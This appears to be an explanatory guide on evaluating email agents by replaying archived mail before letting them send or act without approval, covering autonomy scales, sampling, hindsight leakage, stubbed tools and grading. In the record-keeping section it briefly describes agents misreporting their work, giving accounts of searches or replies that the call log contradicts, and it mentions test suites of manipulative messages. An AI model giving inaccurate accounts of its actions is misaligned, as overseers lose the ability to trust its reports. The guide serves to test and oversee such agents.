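# Testing Email Agents on Past Mail Before Giving Them More Autonomy

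## Email agents, levels of autonomy and the idea of a replay test

An email agent is a language model with tools that reads incoming mail and can sort it, draft replies, send them, or change records in connected systems such as an order database. Before a business lets an agent act without a person checking each step, it can test the agent with a replay. In a replay, the agent processes messages that arrived weeks or months ago, without sending or changing anything, and the business reviews what the agent would have done. Replays are easy to run because the archive already exists, and mistakes in them harm nobody, but it is harder to determine how well a good score predicts the agent's performance on next month's mail.

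For example, an invented wholesaler that supplies cafés and small shops receives 200 messages per working day and keeps one year's archive of 50,000 incoming messages. Forty percent of the messages, about 80 a day, are questions about where an order is. About five a year are requests to change the bank details the wholesaler holds for a supplier. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, but fraudsters also fake such requests to divert the next payment.

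### What the agent consists of

The wholesaler's agent consists of a model, instructions, access to the mailbox, and tools that connect to other systems. The instructions are plain text that sets out the business's tone, its returns policy and the cases that must go to a person. Mailbox access is also a set of tools. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the directory entry for the connector between the company's Claude models and a Gmail account, lists 24 of them. Some only read mail (search_threads, get_thread), some sort it (label_message, trash_thread), one writes a draft (create_draft), and three send mail to other people (reply, send_message, forward). According to Google's guide to connecting agents to its office software, the agent inherits the permissions of the user it works for, so an agent on a shared sales mailbox can generally see whatever the sales staff can see.

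Suppose a café owner writes on a Tuesday morning that order 4817 was due yesterday and has not arrived. The agent program gives the model the message, the instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs text, which can include requests to run tools. It first requests the earlier messages in the thread, and the program fetches them. The model then requests a lookup of order 4817, and the order system shows that the goods left the warehouse on Monday and the carrier expects to deliver them on Wednesday. Finally, the model writes a two-sentence reply and requests either `create_draft` or `reply`.

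Permission applies at that last step, because the model only produces the request. Ordinary software around it then runs the request, holds it for a clerk or refuses it. The wholesaler can therefore restrain the agent by withholding the sending tool, or by supplying it and requiring approval for each use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls what the first restraint limits agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. The second limits autonomy, the extent to which the agent's designers let it operate without user involvement. For example, a calculator program that runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

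A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that was tested. The same model with rewritten instructions or a new refund tool is a different agent for testing purposes. Feng and colleagues apply this principle to their proposed "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the model, prompts, tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, with a quicker procedure for minor updates.

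### Five levels, and what a mistake costs at each

It makes sense to grade an email agent's autonomy by what it may do without prior approval, because that determines whether a clerk or a customer sees a mistake first.

| Level | What the agent may do without approval | Typical cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0: sort | Label and file messages, flag urgent ones | Staff see a message late or never |
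| 1: draft | Also write replies, which a person checks and sends | A minute of a clerk's time, or more if the clerk misses the error |
| 2: send | Also send replies in named categories, such as order status | A customer acts on wrong information |
| 3: act | Also take limited actions, such as refunds up to a ceiling | Money or records to put right |
| 4: run the mailbox | Handle all mail, with review afterwards | One mistake can repeat until a reviewer notices it |

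Sorting mail is mostly harmless. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes letting several agents manage an inbox while rejecting every reply they draft, and jokes that people now have a new excuse for not answering, which is that the agent never flagged the message. Missed messages are the real risk at level 0, and they are hard to detect because an unanswered message leaves nothing in the sent folder. The level limits what an agent can do directly, but the size of the loss still depends on the message. A misfiled legal notice could do the wholesaler more harm than a hundred clumsy replies.

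Reviewing an agent's drafts takes effort even when they contain no errors. Siegler finds it tedious, and a clerk who rewrites half of the drafts may save no time at all. Drafting does give the user a chance to correct a message before it goes out. When Claude gained the ability to send email, Digital Trends noted that a badly worded message is easy to fix in the compose window but not after it has been sent.

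Moving from drafting to sending therefore changes the consequences of an ordinary error the most. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance scheme from ExxonMobil, draws a similar line between the second and third levels of its scale of permitted autonomy. An agent at the second level gives advice, which can make a human decision worse, while at the third level its failures become actions. The scheme requires those actions to have human approval, be reversible, or come with some way to limit the damage. The wholesaler can't count on recalling an email from a customer's inbox, so if it drops approval, it needs a way to limit the damage, perhaps a ten-minute delay before sending or a same-day check of sent mail.

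The refund ceiling limits the loss on each message but not the number of messages, so a hundred wrong refunds of £40 would cost £4,000. At levels 2 and 3, the list of named categories keeps bank-details requests away from the agent, but level 4 removes that protection. If staff review the mailbox once a week, 1,000 messages go through between reviews. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at the comparable point on their scale to come more often from design or specification than from errors in execution. An example here would be an instruction sheet that never mentioned bank details.

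A business can set different levels of autonomy for different kinds of email. The wholesaler, for example, could let the agent send order-status replies but only draft replies to complaints.

### Other scales

Published scales divide the ground differently, and their numbers do not line up. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the family back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and on through the car industry's levels of driving automation. It then adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues, who sort agents by the role left to the user:

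- Operator (level 1): the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
- Collaborator (level 2): user and agent plan and work side by side, and the user can take over at any time.
- Consultant (level 3): the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- Approver (level 4): the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- Observer (level 5): the user can read the logs and press an off-switch.

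*Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. A vendor who advertises a level 3 agent without naming the scale tells the buyer very little.

The levels also fit email only loosely. The wholesaler's drafting agent is near the operator level, because it executes nothing until a person approves. Once it sends order-status replies on its own and passes the rest to staff, it is close to the approver level. The two levels in between describe long joint projects (the paper's running example is a research report on the economic effects of generative AI) and are less useful for a mailbox full of short tasks.

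Both Feng and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues argue that how much autonomy to give an agent is a decision separate from how capable it is. In the ExxonMobil scheme, assessors first establish what an agent can do, which sets the highest level open to it. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable and choose a lower level if it is not. Zheng and colleagues describe an enterprise data-engineering agent that the company deliberately kept at a lower permitted level despite its high capability rating, and they expect most applications to stay on the lowest three of their five levels. On this view, a high test score removes one objection to giving an agent more autonomy, but the business still has to decide whether it can accept the errors that remain.

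### Sending without approval

Until the summer of 2026, Claude could at most draft email through Anthropic's own mailbox connectors. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that on July 7 the Microsoft 365 connector gained tools to draft, send and organise email, which administrators had to enable. The Gmail connector gained the ability to send in August. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, called sending the notable omission until then, and noted that Claude still sent nothing unless a user asked it to reply. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* collected reactions from users, one of whom feared that an invented answer would expose their costs or another client's intellectual property.

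Anthropic kept approval as the default at launch. In late October its support page, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, still described Claude as asking before each send, reply or forward unless someone changed the setting. By late November Anthropic had limited this default to use "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, Claude can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. On Team and Enterprise plans, owners decide whether members may let Claude send without asking each time.

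Those three words matter because Auto mode is becoming the default. An October 22 update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. If a small business on a Team plan never opens its settings, its agent could send mail that no clerk has read.

Anthropic argues for the change by saying that human approval was weaker than it looked. In Claude Code, its programming tool, users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company then had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large, but the test used shell commands in an environment where the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The same article reports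 that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so people seem to read more closely when given something substantial. A draft to a known customer may be closer to a plan than to a permission prompt, though the study did not test email.

Even a very good check of this kind would not answer the wholesaler's main question. The check in Claude Code is designed to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A polite reply that promises delivery on Wednesday when the order system lists Friday meets that description only because, like every email, it goes outside.

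The vendors' settings also don't match the levels in the table. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, for the version of Claude that works in a web browser, describes three modes: approve every action, let the automated check decide, or skip both. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced human-in-the-loop settings and activity auditing that administrators can use for agents built by staff. A setting that covers a whole session, or every use of the sending tool, treats a reply about order status the same as one about bank details. The business has to make that distinction itself, and it needs some evidence to base it on.

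### Replay, pass bar and promotion

Siegler gathered that evidence informally, by checking the inbox alongside the agents at first and stopping after a few months without trouble. A business can gather it more deliberately by running the agent version under test on past messages. It cuts each one off at the point where the agent would have had to act, and gives the agent tools that return recorded answers and change nothing. It then grades the results against what a competent clerk should have done. Vendors already sell software for this.

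The pass bar is the result that an agent must reach in the test. The business sets it beforehand, because a manager who has already seen the score is likely to justify a bar that the agent clears. Promotion moves an agent to a higher autonomy level, for all mail or for one category, after it clears the bar. Demotion moves it back down. The wholesaler might decide that its drafting agent can start sending order-status replies if it handles an agreed number of archived order-status messages without giving a wrong delivery date or including one customer's details in a reply to another.

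Feng and colleagues sketch a related procedure called "assisted evaluation," in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a threshold, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, then more help, until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs to reach the threshold determines its level of autonomy. For a mailbox, it is more cautious to start with sorting and increase autonomy from there. But their procedure also measures how often the agent needs to ask for help, which a plain replay does not.

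Three other kinds of test are easy to confuse with a replay:

- In a shadow run, the agent processes live incoming mail while people do the actual work.
- In a simulation, the agent corresponds with invented customers, usually played by another language model, who can answer back.
- In a staged release, the agent handles a small share of live mail for real, and the business enlarges the share as results hold.

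Only a replay test can start this afternoon on a year of the wholesaler's own correspondence, but its weak points also come from using past mail. The café owner in the archive was replying to the clerk's email, so the archive doesn't show how the owner would have replied to the agent's.

The archive is also lopsided, with about 20,000 order-status questions but only about five requests to change bank details. A random sample of 1,000 messages would miss all five about nine times in ten. An agent that acted on all five without checking them, but handled everything else correctly, would score 99.99% on the full archive.

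## Building a replay from past mail

Researchers replayed archived email to test spam filters long before language models could answer email. In 2005 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared software tests hosted by the US standards institute NIST, added a spam track. *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) describes how 53 filters processed stored mailboxes one message at a time, in order of arrival, while a toolkit compared each classification with a human assessor's. Cormack and Lynam's slides, *TREC 2005 Spam Track* (2005), call this "Simulate (replay) incoming email stream". The rules barred filters from using the network, which kept the test repeatable and prevented filters from consulting blacklists from a later date.

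A spam filter only has to label each message. An email agent also looks up orders and asks to send replies, so its replay needs the order system as it stood on the day, and something harmless to receive the request to send. For the wholesaler, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the period to take mail from.
2. Sample incoming messages from that period.
3. Cut each thread at the sampled message, which leaves a thread prefix.
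4. Restore the customer records, help articles and date as they stood at that moment.
5. Stub the tools, so that each returns a recorded or invented answer and changes nothing.
6. Run the candidate, the agent version under test, on each prefix.
7. Record every action it proposes.

### Choosing the messages

A uniform sample gives every incoming message in the period the same chance of selection, so the candidate's error rate on the sample estimates its error rate on all of that period's mail. OpenAI samples this way to forecast how a new ChatGPT model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew user messages uniformly from past conversations, deleted everything after each selected message and had the new model write the next response. The wholesaler should also draw messages rather than threads. If it drew threads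 and tested only the opening email, it would never test the agent on a café owner's third message about the same missing crate.

A random sample from three months of mail is likely to be more representative than the newest messages, and drawing it takes hardly any more work. De Mello's guide for the email software company Nylas, *How to Evaluate an Email AI Agent*, recommends a test set of 200 to 500 labelled real messages, and its sample code requests 300 from the mailbox listing. If the listing starts with the newest mail, those 300 messages cover a day and a half at the wholesaler, and a good share of them could be about one broken-down lorry.

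Leaving out awkward messages distorts the estimate too. For *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from about 350,000 support transcripts at the communications company Dialpad. They generated 1,800 candidate scenarios and kept 500 for which GPT-5.5 had successfully produced a conversation. That may be acceptable for ranking models, but a business that filtered its archive this way would remove the messages its agent is most likely to get wrong. Leaving messages out is sometimes unavoidable. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments because their software could not process them, and they note that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. Much of the wholesaler's difficult mail has a photo or an invoice attached. If the replay can't load attachments,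 a good score doesn't justify letting the agent handle messages that have them.

Rare but dangerous messages, such as the five bank-details requests, need a separate, enriched sample. The wholesaler can include all five, along with every legal notice and every refund request above the ceiling. A keyword search will find some of these messages, and the log of changes to supplier records can be used to find others that don't contain the word "bank". De Mello keeps a separate suite for messages that try to manipulate the agent, and a single unauthorised action in that suite fails the run.

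The enriched sample shouldn't go into the same average as the uniform one. Suppose refund requests make up 4% of the mail, and the candidate mishandles 10% of them and 1% of everything else. Its error rate on the whole mailbox is 0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 1% = 1.36%, but it would be 5.5% on a test set that is half refunds. To recover the true rate, the business weights each category's error rate by its share of real mail, as in the sum above. Williams and colleagues also suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, to catch failures too rare to appear in a uniform sample.

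Recent mail probably resembles next month's mail more closely than older mail does, but a full year includes the December rush. Williams and colleagues used a long window and later suspected that newer traffic would have worked better. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it, though they note that changes to the models' standing instructions make this comparison less clear. A reasonable compromise for the wholesaler is to estimate error rates from the last three months of mail, about 12,500 messages, and to add last December's mail if the agent will be working this December.

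Finally, the wholesaler has to use different messages for tuning and testing. Staff will rewrite the agent's instructions after reading its mistakes, and a message that prompted a rewrite is no longer a fair test. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank Nubank split 8,000 real conversations with its card-delivery agent into two equal sets, using one to configure simulated customers and the other for validation.

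All threads from one customer belong on the same side of the split. A café owner may write about one short delivery in three separate threads and call it "the usual problem" in each. If one thread is in the tuning half and the other two are in the test half, someone may explain the phrase in the agent's instructions. The agent will then handle the two test threads correctly without having become any better at handling mail from other customers.

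Splitting by date prevents a different error, tuning on mail that arrived after the test mail. Cormack's (2006) *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes a task in which filters could learn from the first 90% of each mailbox and were tested on the rest. The wholesaler could combine the splits by customer and date by tuning on mail from 70% of its customers in the first nine months and testing on mail from the other 30% in the last three. If mail volume is even across customers and months, that gives 3,750 test messages, about 1,500 of them on order status. It also leaves 20,000 messages unused, but the archive is large enough to do without them.

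### How hindsight leaks into a refund thread

Hindsight leakage occurs when information from after the cut-off reaches the agent. Suppose a café owner writes to a wholesaler on 3 March to say that two crates of oat milk in order 5120 arrived leaking, and asks for £36 back. The wholesaler's help article says refunds above £25 need a photo. A clerk asks for one, the owner sends it the next day, and on 5 March the clerk pays the refund and confirms it by email. In June the wholesaler raises the photo threshold in the article to £50.

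The replay tests the agent on the message of 3 March, where the right response is to ask for a photo. The clerk's reply is the most obvious leak of that answer. Deleting the later messages from the thread doesn't fully remove the leak, because the agent can search the rest of the mailbox, where the clerk may have forwarded the photo to the warehouse under a new subject line. The cutoff therefore has to apply to the whole mailbox, including any "refunded" label the clerk added later. It should use the time the mail server received each message, since the date in the header depends on the sender's clock. If the live agent will process mail in ten-minute batches, the cutoff moves to the end of the batch, because the owner may have sent a correction by then.

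The customer record leaks later information as well. It now shows a £36 refund on 5 March, so an agent that reads it may tell the owner that the money is already on its way. To prevent this, the wholesaler rebuilds the record from its change log or a nightly backup and hides everything dated after the message. Some systems overwrite fields such as credit limits without keeping a history. If the right answer depends on such a field, the wholesaler can't use the message as a test, and it should count how many messages it loses this way.

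Leakage from the help article is less obvious, and it makes the agent look worse than it is. An agent that reads the June version will offer the refund without asking for a photo, and a grader working from the clerk's reply will mark that as a mistake. The wholesaler can restore the version in force on 3 March. It can also use today's article, because the promoted agent will handle future mail, but then it must grade the old message by today's rule, not by the clerk's reply.

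Filtering articles by publication date would not have caught the rewrite. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured the same problem on the public web. They took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and limited Google searches to pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. One was a missile-tracking page from 2017 that its owners had kept updating through 2023. Other pages had wrong dates, or showed old text next to a sidebar of current headlines.

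El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much the leaks helped on 93 questions for which a page had revealed the answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A model that read only clean pages scored 0.24, and one that read the leaking pages scored 0.11. Forecasting is very different from customer service, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but a help article with an old publication date and new text can leak later information in the same way. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, dated snapshots, which are much easier to make of one company's help articles than of the web.

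The model's training data may also reveal what happened later. They are unlikely to include the wholesaler's private mail, but they may well include news of a carrier's strike or a product recall. Telling the model to ignore anything after 3 March is unreliable because, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues, language models can't dependably identify when their knowledge dates from. Testing on mail that arrived after the training data end avoids the problem, which is another reason to prefer recent messages. The agent still needs 3 March as its current date, or it will misread words like "yesterday" in the thread.

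Test builders can also leave clues. For the 2005 track, Cormack and Lynam mixed about 50,000 new spam messages into genuine mail from the energy company Enron that was several years older. They rewrote the headers to match, then searched for giveaways and found a handful, including incorrect uses of daylight saving time. If the wholesaler adds invented bank-details requests to its five real ones, it needs to search for giveaways too.

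### Answering the agent's tool calls

When the candidate asks for order 5120, something has to answer. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe three replay modes for agents that investigate database faults at Oracle:

- Narrate: a person steps through the record of an old run, and nothing runs again.
- Mock: a new model or new instructions work through the old case and receive the tool outputs from the original run.
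- Live: the original plan runs again on live systems and may get different results, because the world has changed.

A promotion test needs mock mode. Narrating an old run only helps staff understand what went wrong in it. In live mode, the agent would find order 5120 already refunded, and with a working reply tool it could email the café owner about milk from last March.

Recorded outputs are the most faithful answers, but they exist only for calls that an agent has already made. The wholesaler's clerks looked things up on a screen, so the company has no recordings for its first replay and has to build the answers from dated records. Once an agent is sorting or drafting mail, the company can record each run for the next test.

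A candidate may also make calls that the earlier agent never made, such as a check for previous refunds. The replay tool in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) stops with an error if the new run calls a stubbed tool more or fewer times than the old one did. That is safer than returning the wrong recording. But the errors will cluster on messages where the candidate behaves differently from the earlier agent, and those messages matter most for the comparison. If the wholesaler dropped those messages, the two versions would look more alike than they are.

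Chronicle can also run some steps for real while replaying the rest from the recording, which matters when a tool contains its own safety check. Chawla and Koul built six small incidents, one of them an email sent to too broad an audience, wrote a guard for each, and generated 192 faulty or altered versions of the guards. Tests that ran the guard's code flagged 51, including every version that let the unsafe action through, while tests that stubbed everything flagged none. The benchmark is tiny and uses scripted stand-ins for the model, but the wholesaler would have the same problem if its refund tool enforces the ceiling. A stub that always returns "refund paid" never tests the ceiling, so the tool's own code should run against a sandbox copy of the accounts.

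Invented tool outputs can fill gaps in the archive. Laskar and colleagues had a language model write each tool's output to suit the scenario, because fixed outputs could not reflect the customer's situation or what had happened earlier in the conversation. Their system covers 281 tools and can simulate failures. In a replay, however, an invented fact may contradict the archive. If the model invents a delivery date of Thursday, a reply that promises Thursday is correct for the test even though the clerk wrote Wednesday, and the grader has to see the invented output to mark the reply correctly. OpenAI has tested how realistic it can make such outputs for its coding agents.

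A simpler method is to write the tools' answers by hand. In *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026), a testing system from the chatbot company Yellow.ai, each test has a script of customer messages and a fixed answer for every tool. The system sends the messages one at a time, adds each to the conversation, responds to tool calls with the fixed answers and stores the full transcript. Yellow.ai generates its scripts from written requirements, but archived emails could take their place.

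A scripted customer can't react to the agent's replies. On the refund thread, the system would send the complaint, let the agent reply, and then send the owner's second email with the photo. If the agent had refused the refund instead of asking for a photo, that second email would make no sense. Starting a separate test at each incoming message avoids this, because the history then contains the clerk's real reply. But the agent then never has to deal with the consequences of its own emails. Chaitanya and Gundakaram also acknowledge that a fixed answer tests only one branch of the agent's instructions, and that their tests miss intermittent tool failures unless someone writes them in.

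Read-only live access takes the least preparation and returns data in the right format. It works for facts that don't change, such as the list of items in a completed order. For facts that do change, it gives the agent current values, which causes the same leaks as in the refund thread. The read-only restriction also has to be set in the access rights, not just in the agent's instructions.

The replay mailbox has to keep track of the agent's changes, because an agent that saves a draft may look for it later. *EmailBench* (2026) runs a mock mail service over a frozen set of messages. *ClawsBench* (2026) mocks Gmail and four other office services, and takes a snapshot before each task so that one test can't affect the next. *ClawsBench* also compared its mock services with responses from real accounts and found 11 recurring classes of bug in the mocks. A business that builds a copy of its mailbox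 should expect to debug the copy before blaming the agent for a strange result.

### Running the candidate and keeping the record

Most agents can start fresh on each message, so the messages can be in any order. An agent that remembers earlier mail or learns from corrections has to go through the archive in chronological order, and the timing of the corrections can affect its results. The 2005 spam track gave each filter the right answer immediately after it classified a message. Real users take longer, so in 2006 Cormack added a version with an average delay of 500 to 1,000 messages, and most filters did worse. At the wholesaler, that delay would be two and a half to five days.

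Chawla and Koul point out that language models can also give different outputs on identical inputs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. One correct response to a bank-details request is therefore weak evidence that the agent handles such requests reliably. Since the enriched sample is small, the wholesaler can run each message in it ten times.

The stub for `reply` should store the text and recipients and return the same confirmation as the real tool, without sending anything. The record should contain the exact contents of every tool request, including lookups and requests that the surrounding software would have blocked. It should also show when the agent handed a message to a person or decided to do nothing, and identify the model, instructions and tool versions.

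Software outside the agent should keep this record. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn. They propose logging each call independently and comparing the log with the agent's account. An email agent might state in its closing summary that it asked the customer for a photo when the log shows it sent no reply.

It helps to store the clerk's action alongside the agent's proposal, but that action may not be the right answer. One TREC mailbox belonged to a person known as Mr. X, who reported his filter's mistakes as he noticed them. When Cormack and Lynam rechecked the resulting labels, they found 421 spam messages marked as legitimate among about 49,000 messages. Those errors would have inflated the best filters' measured false alarm rate more than tenfold if left uncorrected.

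### What Intercom's Batch test covers

Intercom offers a simple version of a replay for its customer-service agent, Fin. As Sher explains in *Batch test Fin AI Agent*, staff assemble groups of up to 50 questions. Intercom can generate these from the last 30 to 90 days of conversations, on all topics or a single one, and staff can also type or upload their own. Fin answers each question, and staff rate the answers and check which help content it used.

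Intercom's Batch test makes no live calls. When Fin would normally look something up, it receives sample data, and Intercom marks the answer to show this. Fin's tasks, procedures and workflows don't run. The screen only shows which ones a real conversation would have triggered.

For the wholesaler, this would show whether Fin finds the photo rule and explains it clearly. It wouldn't show whether Fin gives each café the right delivery date, because the date would come from sample data. Wrong dates are the main ordinary risk once an agent sends order-status replies. The test would also show whether the refund procedure starts when it should, but not whether it pays the right amount or stops at the ceiling. Batch test can't process images, so staff couldn't test how Fin handles the photo of the leaking crates. Fin answers a generic preview user by default, but staff can select a real customer.

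Batch test also works on single questions rather than threads. An uploaded file has one column, with no place for earlier emails. Batch test can quickly find gaps in help articles, and it could support a decision to let an agent draft answers to general questions. A business that wants an agent to send order-status replies or pay refunds needs the fuller procedure.

### Using correspondents' mail

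The café owner wrote to get a refund and never agreed to take part in a software test. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a business may reuse personal data without fresh consent if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this rule to a test database in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, copied data on about a third of its private customers into the database after a server fault in 2018 and left it there. A hacker got into the database the following year and told the company. Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi about €248,000, in part for keeping the copy for nearly 18 months without a purpose.

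The court accepted the copying. In *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the law firm Bird & Bird explains that correcting errors helped Digi perform the subscription contracts for which it had collected the data. But according to a summary by Digital Policy Alert, a business may not keep such a copy after testing ends.

Testing an email agent is further from the original purpose than repairing a fault, though not very far if the agent will answer the same kind of email. Under the regulation, a business must consider the link between the two purposes, what correspondents would reasonably expect, how the new use could affect them, how sensitive the data are, and what safeguards are in place. It must also be able to demonstrate compliance, so the wholesaler should write down its reasoning before it copies anything.

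One good safeguard is to keep the mail where it already is. The owners of the private TREC mailboxes never handed over their mail, but ran the participants' filters on it themselves. That is harder with a hosted model, because each test message goes to the model's vendor. If the wholesaler is still comparing vendors, a replay sends its customers' mail to companies it may never hire.

De Mello advises redacting names and addresses before storing test messages, and Chronicle removes secrets as it records. But crude redaction can ruin an email test. A fraudster who asks for new bank details may write from a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter. If both become "[address]", the agent loses the clue it should have noticed. Consistent pseudonyms that keep the one-letter difference between the domains work better.

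The wholesaler wants to keep a frozen test set for every future version of the agent, but this conflicts with its duty to delete. It can instead keep a list of message identifiers, delete the copied messages after each test, and rebuild the set from the archive for the next one. It can do this for as long as it has grounds to keep the archive.

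## Scoring what the agent would have done

After a replay, the wholesaler has a record of what the agent proposed for each message and must decide which proposals were good enough. On the thread about the leaking oat milk, a good agent asks for a photo before it offers the £36 refund. There are four places in the thread where an agent can go wrong, and a single score would not show where it did.

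| What to score | A mistake on the oat milk thread | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision: reply, ask, escalate or ignore | Promises the refund without asking for a photo | By rule, once a person has listed the acceptable decisions |
| Recipients and attachments | Copies in another café or attaches its invoice | By rule |
| Actions and their parameters | Pays £63, or refunds order 5102 | By rule |
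| Text | Misstates the policy, or blames the customer | Dates and amounts by rule, the rest by judgement |

### What software can check

Recipients and attachments are the easiest part to score because ordinary code can check them. It can compare the addresses on a proposed reply with those already in the thread, and the customer number on an attached invoice with the sender's. The code should flag a new address for a person to review rather than mark it wrong, because a café owner may have asked the wholesaler to copy in a bookkeeper.

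For actions, checking the result is better than checking the steps taken to reach it, since an agent may open the customer record before or after the order record. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and examined the records in each simulated system after the agent had finished. A run passes only if the agent has made every required change and no others. For an approved refund, the wholesaler would look for one payment of £36 to the right café and no other change in the sandbox accounts. Across 14 models, in an average of 10% of failed runs, the agent made a change to a record that went through but was wrong.

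A tool call that runs without an error is weak evidence that the agent completed its task. On *EmailBench*, which Microsoft researchers built, the best of eight models completed only 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls succeeded. Some tasks needed tools or mailboxes that the agents didn't have, so the low completion rate reflects the benchmark as much as the models. Rule-based checks can also miss failures. One agent sorting an inbox satisfied all six automatic checks, then ran out of steps before finishing the job. Only a written criterion, graded by a language model, caught the failure.

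Rules can also be too strict. A search for the word "Wednesday" fails a reply that correctly says "tomorrow". A model can help by extracting the promised date, which code then compares with the order system. Models are good at this sort of matching. *EnronQA* (2025) used a model to compare answers to questions about Enron emails with known correct answers. An author checked 200 of the model's verdicts by hand and disagreed with four. The paper attributes this accuracy to the task requiring no subjective judgement.

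### When a question is the right answer

A marking scheme that rewards only finished replies will lead the wholesaler to prefer an agent that guesses. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this when it tested a financial platform's customer-service agent on 200 past conversations. It counted a turn as correct if the agent gave an applicable answer, asked a necessary question or took the proper action, such as handing over to staff. A question was wrong if the help articles already contained a precise answer. For example, the agent at first responded to "Unfreeze my withdrawal" with a generic question, although an article on withdrawal restrictions covered it. When another customer's asset seemed to vanish after a transfer, the agent should have asked a question, but it chose an article that was too specific.

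After the team retrained the model that makes this decision, the agent got 612 of 632 turns (97%) right. A conversation passed only if every turn was right, and 181 of 200 (90.5%) passed. The team had not yet labelled questions and handovers thoroughly enough to score them separately, so these figures don't show how often the agent asked when it should have.

The wholesaler should count unnecessary escalations and missed escalations separately. An agent that escalates every message makes no dangerous decisions but saves nobody any work, while one that never escalates will eventually answer a legal notice by itself. Some messages have two acceptable decisions. If the café owner doesn't say which order leaked, the agent could ask or find the only recent order with oat milk in it.

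### The clerk's reply as an answer key

The email the clerk sent is a convenient answer to score against because nearly every message already has one, but it is only one of several acceptable responses. Another clerk might have telephoned or offered replacement crates. The policy may also have changed since, as the photo threshold did in June.

The clerk may also have been wrong. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had human reviewers compare case notes by Airbnb's support staff with notes from a model. For English cases, the reviewers scored the staff's notes 0.80 out of 1 for truthfulness and the model's 0.92. Staff write notes in a hurry and for colleagues, so their emails to customers may well be more accurate. Still, a business that has never checked its clerks' accuracy shouldn't assume it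 is close to 100%.

A better answer key lists what any good response must do. Two clerks who haven't seen the agent's output each write down which decisions are acceptable, which facts a reply must include and what it must leave out. They treat the old reply as one piece of evidence. A manager settles their disagreements. If the clerks often disagree on a point, the agent's instructions are probably unclear about it.

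At three minutes a message, this would take one clerk nearly 190 hours for the 3,750 test messages. For most order-status questions, though, the order record supplies the required facts automatically, so the clerks can concentrate on a sample of those questions and on all the other messages.

### Three ways to grade the text

**Text similarity** compares the agent's reply with the clerk's. BLEU, an old measure from machine translation, counts shared runs of words, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning. Hong and Li (2026), in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, generated replies to 216 real Enron emails and compared them with what the recipients had written. A model that could see similar past exchanges scored 1.8 out of 100 on BLEU and 86.1 on BERTScore. Adding information about the writer's habits raised the scores to 2.7 and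 86.6. The replies look worthless on BLEU and nearly perfect on BERTScore, but neither score shows whether anyone could have sent them. Hong and Li note that other replies may be as suitable as the ones the recipients wrote.

The measures also miss the errors that matter. "Your order will arrive on Wednesday" and "Your order will arrive on Friday" differ by only one word, so they score as similar even if one of the dates is wrong. *BALSAM* (2025), a benchmark for Arabic language models, compared BLEU, BERTScore and a third such measure with human ratings on several kinds of writing. The correlations varied widely between categories and were low on average. Similarity scores may help a person find the replies that differ most from the clerk's and read those first, but they shouldn't count towards a pass.

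In **blind side-by-side grading**, a grader sees two replies in random order, without being told who wrote which, and picks the better one. This works well for choosing between two versions of an agent. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people preferred a retrained Airbnb support model's replies in 60% of comparisons and its predecessor's in 33%. But the winning reply may still be unfit to send, for example when both replies promise the wrong date.

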